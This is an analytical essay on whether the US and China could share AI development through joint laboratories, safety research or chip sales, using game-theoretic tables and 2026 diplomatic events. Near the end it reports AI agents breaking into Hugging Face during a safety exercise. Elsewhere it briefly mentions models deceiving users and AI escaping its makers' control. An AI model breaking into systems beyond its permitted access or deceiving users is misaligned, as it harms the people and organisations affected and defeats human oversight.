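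Neither the American nor the Chinese government is proposing a joint project. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, President Trump has made clear that he doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue will cover testing methods and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Researchers, however, have designed several joint projects, which differ mainly in who would own the results, who could use them and who would learn the methods.

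### What would make up for a lost lead

Suppose the two states will again divide a stake of 100, this time in proportion to their AI capability. At a ratio of 2, the leader gets 67 and the follower 33. A joint project that gives both equal access would bring the split to 50 each, moving 17 from the leader to the follower. If the project also saves each side 5 in costs, the leader still ends up 12 worse off. A project that saves the same costs but keeps the ratio at 2 leaves each side 5 better off.

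The leader has more reason to join if racing endangers both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The next table uses that figure, but its other numbers are invented. A joint project cuts the risk to 5 percent because nobody has to hurry, and a catastrophe leaves each side with −100. At a ratio of 2, for example, the leader's expected payoff from racing is 0.85 × 67 − 0.15 × 100, or about 42.

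| Leader's capability divided by follower's | Leader, if they race | Follower, if they race | Each side, with equal access | Payment the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 32 | 23 | 42.5 | None |
| 2 | 42 | 13 | 42.5 | None |
| 4 | 53 | 2 | 42.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 61 | −6 | 42.5 | 18 |

The project raises the combined result by 30 in every row, so the follower gains more than the leader loses and could compensate the leader if it were able to pay in advance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might enter an AI agreement, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks disaster is. In the illustration, a leader that expects 80 of the stake would join without payment if its loss from a catastrophe were more than about 205, rather than 100.

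Shared danger also gives the follower a reason to accept a project that preserves the lead. At a ratio of 2, such a project would be worth 58 to the leader and 27 to the follower, and both would do better than in a race.

All this depends on the joint project being safer. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organization Forethought, tentatively favors such a project but warns that bureaucracy could make it incompetent and so contribute to a disaster. If the risk stayed at 15 percent, the combined result wouldn't rise, and the follower could at best compensate the leader for exactly what the leader lost.

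### One laboratory for two governments

Goldstein and Salib (2025) make the most direct proposal for the United States and China in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint laboratory called OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into it. The staff would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. In their earlier article on DeepSeek, Goldstein and Salib suggested equal tax revenue from the profits, equal control, and a chief executive from each country.

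Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its model. But if each country only promised to hand over its best model, it could keep a better one hidden. To prevent this, Goldstein and Salib propose that researchers from both countries build the best model together.

Each government would still have to be confident that the other had no better laboratory elsewhere. A government with a secret laboratory would have its own advances as well as everything learned at OpenSeek. Goldstein and Salib think a secret laboratory would be hard to hide because the most powerful systems will probably need very large facilities. Their argument is less reassuring if a country can make a better model by adding a few secret discoveries to the shared work.

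A leader may find it harder to divide its computing power than to share its model. Suppose its model is twice as good as the follower's and it has four times as many chips, making its total capability eight times as great. Sharing the model would reduce that ratio to 4 and lower the leader's part of the stake of 100 from 89 to 80. Dividing the chips equally as well would lower it to 50. A leader might therefore share the model and keep its chips, which would raise the follower's part from 11 to 20.

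Goldstein and Salib admit that a clear leader has reason to keep racing. They compare AI to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, but one who starts half a mile from the finish should run. Their proposal is therefore meant for rivals who are nearly even, and the two governments may disagree about whether they are. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told VOA that he thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the leader expects 70 of the stake and the follower expects 50, no division of 100 will satisfy both. But once the risks of catastrophe used above are included, they would expect a total of 72 from racing and 85 from the joint project, so a deal would still be possible.

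### Laboratories on the model of CERN

European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members pay according to national income, and it publishes its results and does no military research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for a similar laboratory for AI, and *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) reports that he wanted it to share its results globally. A follower could then read the findings without joining. The leader would give up any advantage it might have had in that research, so publication suits work that neither side would have kept secret.

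The name now covers very different projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a laboratory that would supply computing power to researchers, and another that would work on public goods such as clean energy. A third version would let businesses in the participating countries use a model through an API, which means they could send it requests without holding a copy. Those countries would get a level gain from using the model, but most of the growth gain from knowing how to build the next one would stay with whoever ran the project. Companies already trade on somewhat similar terms. In October 2026 Amazon's cloud business began offering a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Global Times' *China-US co-op promising in tech, risk management* reports that the two share the revenue.

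CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory because competing in large AI models costs too much for any single European government or company. Its members would mostly be followers combining against stronger competitors, so none would have much of a lead to give up. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution that would have the sole right to develop advanced AI and would distribute the benefits equally among its members. If twenty countries joined, the leader would receive 5 percent of the benefits, which only a great fear of disaster could make attractive. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* outlines a "CERN for AI" but leaves open how the project would commercialize its intellectual property. That choice could determine whether a leader and a follower would accept the project.

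### A consortium on the model of Intelsat

Intelsat, a consortium that owned and managed a global system of communications satellites, is an example of the terms a leader may accept when it shares technology with allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States had the technology to build the system alone. Under the 1964 agreement, it gave members free access to inventions and technical data. In return, it kept 60.1 percent of the votes, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent, but it still needed some allied votes for important decisions.

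The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a shared system suited that aim better than an American one. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Intelsat is therefore better evidence of how a leader treats its allies than of how it would treat its main rival.

The United States promised to renegotiate in exchange for early control. The new agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the US share of votes at 40 percent. The United States gave up less than it might seem, because everyone had expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade over AI if its dominance is going to increase, as it would if leads compound.

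In the later note, Forethought drafts a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other founding members would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries that comply with limits on training AI, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Only countries would vote. China could join later, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group, presuming that the United States would object. The founders' combined 67 percent is just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so they could outvote China on everything.

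China would also have to stop training the largest models without the project's permission. In return, it would get profits, access to advanced chips and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. A much stronger coalition could later break that promise, which is the commitment problem again. China might accept if its own program were falling hopelessly behind, but the United States would then need an agreement less.

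| Project | Who owns it | Who learns the methods | Who uses the results | Leader compared with no project | Follower compared with no project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeek | Both states equally | Staff from both | Both, with equal computing power | Loses its lead but may be safer | Draws level |
| CERN-style, published results | Member states | Everyone | Everyone | Loses any lead in that research | Gains even if it stays out |
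| CERN-style, API access | Member states | Mostly the project's staff | Businesses in member states | Keeps its lead if it runs the project | Gains use but less know-how |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members, with a US majority | Mostly the companies that build the models | Members, and others with restricted access | Keeps control and shares costs with allies | Gives up its own program for a minority share |

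### Leaving with the knowledge

A member that leaves a joint laboratory keeps what its engineers learned there. American critics of the FSX fighter worried that Japanese engineers would keep what they learned from working on it. In AI, that knowledge might also help the engineers make further progress faster.

Suppose two states share everything in a project whose capability doubles every four months. After a year, each has 8 times the capability it started with. If one then leaves, its capability doubles every five months, while its partner's, without the pooled staff and chips, doubles every six. A year later, the state that left has 42 times its starting capability and its partner has 32 times. If they had stayed together, each would have had 64 times. By leaving, the first state ends up with a third less capability than if it had stayed, but raises its share of the stake from 50 to 57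 percent. A state that cared only about what AI could do for its own economy would stay.

Leaving a joint project becomes more tempting when a follower has learned enough to continue alone. If the follower in the example had left at the start, when it could double only once a year by itself, it would have had 2 after a year, while its partner had 4. After a year in the project, it can leave and pull ahead. Leaving also becomes more tempting when the project slows down, because members then have less left to learn from it. Success alone doesn't always have this effect. A member that waits can take more with it, but as long as the project keeps doubling, it also gives up more by leaving.

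The threat to end cooperation may do little to keep members in a joint project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between a leader and a follower to pause AI development. In the model, a late breakout is irreversible, so any response has to come before it succeeds. The same would apply to a member that secretly used a joint laboratory's discoveries at home. A one-month head start would be worth about 4% of the stake if capability doubles every four months, and 17% if it doubles every month.

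Equal access ensures that the members start from the same point if they separate, but it can't prevent one from growing faster afterwards. The member with more chips and electricity of its own gains most from a breakup, and that member may well be the original leader.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the follower could offer the leader concessions, which might include money, electricity or a settlement of some other dispute. If the follower paid on entry, before it had learned anything, the leader could take the payment and leave, since it starts out knowing the most. The follower would be safer paying in instalments as it gained access.

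With staged release, the leader gives the follower each new model after a delay and gradually shortens the delay. If capability doubles every four months, cutting the delay from four months to three reduces the leader's share of the stake from 67 to 63, and each further month cut lowers it by about another 4. The leader can stop if the follower breaks the agreement. However, a constant delay doesn't keep the capability gap constant. If progress accelerates until capability doubles every two months, a leader with a two-month delay again has twice the follower's capability, and the follower has gained nothing on the leader. The schedule would have to limit the gap itself, which is harder to measure.

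Forethought's plan would give the founding countries shared custody of the project's data centers and its model. Half of the data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and each founder's leadership could shut them down. The project would encrypt the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once the project has created AGI. A member that left would also have to rebuild the model, though its researchers could still use what they had learned. In a project between rivals, the power to shut down the data centers would also let either side halt the other's AI work during an unrelated crisis.

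### Whether rivals would rather cooperate

Some writers think the two countries already have enough reason to cooperate and lack only trust. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare AI to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best to hunt whichever animal the others are hunting.

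AI is a stag hunt only if each country would rather advance with the other than be ahead of it. Babic and Wong point out that one country's use of a model doesn't prevent another from using it. That doesn't mean the countries have this preference, since they can run copies of the same model and use them to design weapons against each other.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a reason why rivals might cooperate. It argues that a race to superintelligence makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But a rival fearing defeat might attack first, and an AI powerful enough to defeat every army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. In the paper's example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks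 there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

Concern about relative gains can change this result. Under Grieco's formula, racing alone is worth 2 + 2k, which is more than the 10 from cooperation when k is above 4. Each side then prefers racing alone to cooperating, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The example also concerns an agreement not to build superintelligence. A joint laboratory that did build it would still carry some of the danger, so cooperation would be worth less than 10.

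In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both expressed preferences that fit a stag hunt. The economists Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and that Dario Amodei would also prefer a pause but thought it very hard to enforce. Trump's reluctance to share the American lead suggests his government's preferences differ.

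Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a longer lead might also bring rising returns. They answer that near-equals gain little from the first steps ahead, but this holds only if small leads don't widen by themselves. Their answer also doesn't apply to a leader that is already well ahead, since rising returns give that leader more reason to continue.

Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about closely matched rivals. In their model, the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are almost level, unless both consider losing control of AI bad enough. They differ from Goldstein and Salib in how they treat a narrow lead. Roussel and colleagues give most of the prize to whoever finishes first, so a little extra effort at the start can decide who gets it. Goldstein and Salib assume that the prize grows with the size of the lead.

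Roussel and colleagues also describe a case in which the leader is far enough ahead to pause safely, but the follower races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A leader's consent may therefore not be enough to secure a pause.

### The Baruch Plan and ITER

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge in stages, as the controls came into force.

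Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, then work out controls, and the great powers would keep their veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

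The sequence of steps in the Baruch Plan protected the United States, which was ahead. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspectors and give up its own program while the United States still had bombs. If the agreement had then collapsed, only the Americans would have had the weapons and the experience of building them. The Soviet Union also had less to lose by refusing because its spies were supplying American designs. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan, so its failure can't be blamed on the sequence alone.

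The precedent fits the Intelsat for AGI fairly well, because China would have to limit its own program in return for promises from a stronger group. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* makes a complaint close to Gromyko's, that arms-control language could "entrench existing technological disparities". The precedent fits OpenSeek less well, because China would have equal control from the start. Both countries would also expect large civilian benefits from AI, whereas the bomb itself had none.

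Rivals joined ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The project grew out of the 1985 Geneva summit, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed cooperation on fusion. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the present agreement in 2006. The European Union covers about 45 percent of the construction costs and the others about 9 percent each, mostly by supplying parts made at home. All members share the knowledge the project generates.

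No ITER member had a working fusion power plant, so none had to give up a commanding lead. The benefits were decades away, and the technology had little direct military use. The United States left during the design phase in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, and the others had little to fear from its absence. A member that leaves ITER can't take the reactor with it, whereas a member that leaves an AI project might take a copy of the model. ITER is therefore a good precedent for sharing costs and knowledge among rivals, but a poor one for persuading a leader to give up an advantage it could soon use.

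ITER's partners planned to start the reactor in 2016 and now expect research operations to begin in 2034. They have been able to wait because nobody had a comparable reactor running elsewhere. If AI capability doubled every four months, a joint laboratory that fell a year behind would have one-eighth the capability of the best national laboratory, so both governments would want their researchers back.

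## Sharing AI research, safety knowledge and chips with a rival

Two rivals that would never run a laboratory together might still share some of what they know about AI, or sell each other the chips that run it. The leader gives up more when what it shares does more to help the follower advance. A warning that a model has escaped its operators' control helps the follower very little, but a copy of the leader's best model could close most of the gap at once.

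### From incident reports to chips

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) rates four areas of safety work. The first, verification, means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed procedures, for example on what counts as an incident and whom to tell. Evaluations test what a model can do, and infrastructure covers shared software and computers for safety research. The ratings are based on whether joint work in each area would advance the most capable AI anywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or create an opening for sabotage.

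| Area | Advances the most capable AI | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Creates an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

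These ratings are judgments, and the paper doesn't measure any of the risks. Protocols rate well because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can also limit what a rival learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution, so they knew beforehand what the visitors could see. Both sides gain from a good verification tool, since each wants to check on the other. But an inspector counting chips in a data center may also learn how its security works, and a rival that helps design a tool could hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying people to find such flaws.

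An incident report can help both countries avoid the same accident, but it also shows the rival what the model could do. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that the durability of an American-Chinese incident channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Methods for testing how much a model can do are riskier to share than tests for false or biased answers, because the techniques that testers use to get a model's best performance are also useful outside the test. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. If only the leader knows such a technique, sharing it helps only the follower.

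Rivals can also learn from test results how far ahead or behind they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that choose between making a technology safer and making it perform better. A state that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to keep up, so accurate results could reduce the danger. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race, which also lowers the risk. But the leader might not want to show a rival how to measure the gap, because the result could reassure the rival.

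Safety training is harder to separate from capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people rate highly. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it also makes the model more useful to customers. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model to explain its behavior. The results might reveal that a model deceives its users, but they might also show engineers how to build a cheaper one. Sharing a method that is new to both sides can benefit both, but if the leader already uses it, the follower gets nearly all the gain in capability.

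Giving model weights to a rival helps it as much as if it had stolen them, and sharing a better training algorithm can give it a growth gain that the leader can't take back. Chips can bring a level gain if the buyer uses them to run finished models, or a growth gain if it uses them for research. A seller can refuse further orders but can't recover the chips it has delivered. Renting out computing power leaves the owner more control because the owner can cut off the customer, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

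### When a safety method is worth giving away

People who favor cooperation on safety can point to the locks on nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation. An accidental explosion in either country could have started a war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. More complicated devices were harder to share because scientists would have had to work together closely and might have given away secrets.

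AI safety methods may resemble the complicated devices more than the simple ones. A method that makes a model reliable also makes it fit for more jobs, including military ones. An army that doesn't trust its AI to follow orders has a strong reason not to use it in combat, so a rival that shared a solution would make that army stronger.

But a leader can benefit from sharing a method even if it helps the rival. In the earlier race for a stake of 100, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a leader twice as capable as its follower could expect a payoff of about 42. The table shows how much a safety method must reduce that risk for the leader to benefit from sharing it.

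| Effect of the method on the follower | Leader's part of the stake | Leader benefits if the risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes 10 percent more capable | 64.5 | 13.9 percent |
| Rises from half to about four-fifths of the leader's capability | 55.8 | 9.0 percent |
| Draws level with the leader | 50 | 5.6 percent |

In the first row, the leader should share the method even if it cuts the risk by only a little more than one percentage point. So doubt about separating safety from capability doesn't by itself rule out sharing. The leader has to compare the effects on safety and capability, and it may know neither well.

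The comparison is less favorable if the method speeds up the follower's growth. If the follower doubles its capability every three and a half months while the leader still takes four, the follower catches up after 28 months. The leader would accept a share that keeps shrinking in return for a lower risk.

The leader's choice also depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. A leader that put the risk at 1 percent could expect 65 from racing. It would refuse to share even the method in the first row, because it would get only 64.5 from sharing even if the method removed the danger completely.

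### Technology in return for restraint

A leader could also ask for something in exchange. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, analyzes a bargain in which the follower stops pursuing the most powerful AI and the leader shares its lesser discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to make weapons.

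In each period of the model, each side decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research has some chance of producing a discovery and some chance of causing an accident that harms both sides. A discovery yields the same benefit in every later period. The side that made it keeps the whole benefit until the other side also has the discovery, and then they split it. Giving away a discovery worth 0.9 therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 a period. Any new discovery by the side in front may turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gets a benefit in every period and the loser takes a loss.

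Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead never changes. The follower does no research. If either side breaks these terms, both go back to racing. The leader benefits because it is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower benefits because it receives a growing stock of technology without having to develop it. Both also benefit because only one side is causing accidents.

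In one of the draft's numerical examples, research succeeds 40 percent of the time, and one discovery in ten leads to transformative AI. The winner's payoff is 1 per period and the loser's is −4.

| Follower's distance behind, in discoveries | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Accepts | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Prefers to race | Race |

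A follower that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one that is far behind has so little chance that the leader sees no need to offer it anything to stop. A deal therefore requires a gap between these extremes, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The effect appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the follower would keep doing research however far behind it was. If those discoveries are worth less, a large enough gap prevents the race, because the follower drops out or accepts the leader's terms.

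Lowering the stakes can make agreement harder. When the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4 and nothing else changes, the leader refuses at every distance, because it no longer fears defeat enough to give anything away.

Paying the follower to stop its research may not work as a substitute for sharing technology. The gap widens with each discovery the leader makes, and eventually the follower may be too far behind to race, so the leader can stop paying. The follower expects this and would rather race while it still can, so the leader has no reason to start paying. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough to threaten a return to the race. In the model, this advantage over money matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

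Stafford and Trager also found that some bargains survive when the follower can do secret research, and some when the leader can hide its discoveries. When the leader can hide discoveries, it hands one over on each of a series of fixed dates, so the follower doesn't need to know when the leader made a new one. But they examined these two kinds of cheating separately, and real rivals would have to worry about both.

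The model also leaves out compounding, since a side's past discoveries don't make its next one more likely. A follower in the model can also do nothing for years and then resume at full strength in the next period. In practice, its researchers would have found other work and its experience would be out of date. If the leader's AI was speeding up the leader's research in the meantime, the follower's threat to race could lose its credibility even while the leader kept every promise. The leader could then stop sharing, just as it could stop paying.

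The draft cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence had thought capable of building a bomb within a decade, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Historians disagree about whether the United States intended this as a trade. Some studies have also found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, and people have the same doubt about sharing AI safety research. The treaty also restricted weaker countries, many of them under a superpower's protection, while both superpowers kept their bombs. So it is a better guide to what the United States might offer a middle-sized country than to what China would accept.

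### What Washington and Beijing have shared

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips because other technologies depend on them. This reasoning is close to Matthews's argument about cumulative gains. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

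The Biden administration kept some scientific cooperation with China going. The two governments' science agreement, first signed in 1979, expired in August 2024, and they renewed it that December for five years. The new version covers only basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also has stronger provisions on sharing data and protecting researchers. Scientists usually publish basic research, so ending cooperation on it would do little to keep the results from a rival.

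Researchers have cooperated more than their governments have. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China became the largest foreign partner in American AI safety research in 2017 and has remained so, although American researchers write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

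The US later loosened its restrictions on chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 this second-tier chip was still the best that China could buy under license. Selling China a second-tier chip is closer to the policy Sullivan had rejected than to his own.

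Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, China is giving up an immediate gain to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off, the same danger a borrower faces under a lease.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the September 2026 AI dialogue, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

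The next exchange was due in November 2026. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent had expected the two sides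 to compare test methods, but news coverage of the summit mentions neither a comparison nor a separate session of the dialogue. The November exchange may have been only the leaders' own conversation.

Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the summit, yet the leaders still reached their understanding, which supports the view that safety cooperation can continue alongside competition. But they promised to follow a rule and, as far as anyone has reported, shared no technical knowledge. The rule is also more closely tied to competition than Bessent suggested. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organization, told VOA that China's military wants AI in order to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Waiting for a human takes time, so each side could gain by secretly breaking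 the rule. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

### Why a government refuses

A government may refuse to share something with a rival because it fears the rival's gain, or for another reason. We can tell which by asking what would change its decision.

| Reason for refusing | What should change the decision | What should make little difference |
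|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | Terms that keep the rival from catching up | Perfect inspection |
| Cheating | Reliable inspection | A larger share of the benefits |
| Leaks | A way to share the use of something without revealing how it works | A promise about how the rival will use it |
| Domestic politics | A new government, or pressure from a different industry | A change in what the rival gains |
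| Doubt about the risk | A serious accident or convincing evidence of danger | A better way to enforce the deal |

Chip exports are the clearer of two cases, and US policy on them points to concern about what China would gain. If the United States feared only that Chinese buyers would break a promise not to pass chips to the army, it could sell the best ones to civilian companies that accepted inspections, but it doesn't license those chips for any Chinese buyer. Fear of leaked chip technology can't explain the policy either, because the restrictions of November 2026 also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Those customers can train a model on the chips but can't take them apart, because they never receive them.

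Domestic politics helps explain where the US sets the limit on chip sales to China. Nvidia profits from H200 sales, the government takes a share, and the Treasury and Commerce Departments have disagreed about how strict to be. But administrations of both parties have kept the best chips from China, so the interests of one party or one company can't fully explain the policy.

The test has a weakness here, because a government that feared China's total strength and did not compare gains would also withhold the best chips. Bessent called American leadership the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which fits either motive. To tell the motives apart, one would have to see whether the United States also refused a sale that clearly strengthened it more than it strengthened China.

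The second case is American reluctance to go beyond talks and accept limits on AI. In September, according to The Straits Times, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He seems concerned with relative gains, but limits that slowed both countries equally wouldn't reduce the American lead. Suppose American AI is twice as capable as Chinese AI, and both go from doubling in capability every four months to doubling every eight. China's lag grows from four months to eight, and the ratio stays at 2, so if the leading country cared only about the ratio, it would have no reason to object.

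So the refusal must have another reason. Trump may expect China to ignore the limits, or to keep copying American discoveries while American companies slow down. He may have had in mind rules that would bind only the American side. Or he may doubt that the danger is serious enough to justify limits. At the Shenzhen summit he called the technology "almost completely good", though he also said "we have to be careful". He has objected to international regulation in general, which suggests that better inspection might not persuade him.

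Recent accidents provide some evidence about that doubt. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Two months later the two governments agreed on a channel for warning each other about such incidents, but Trump still resisted new limits. If the accidents changed his mind, they did so only about warnings. Joint work on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safest areas to share, could settle part of the question. If the two countries could reliably check each other's AI programs and the United States still refused equal limits, fear of cheating would no longer explain its refusal.
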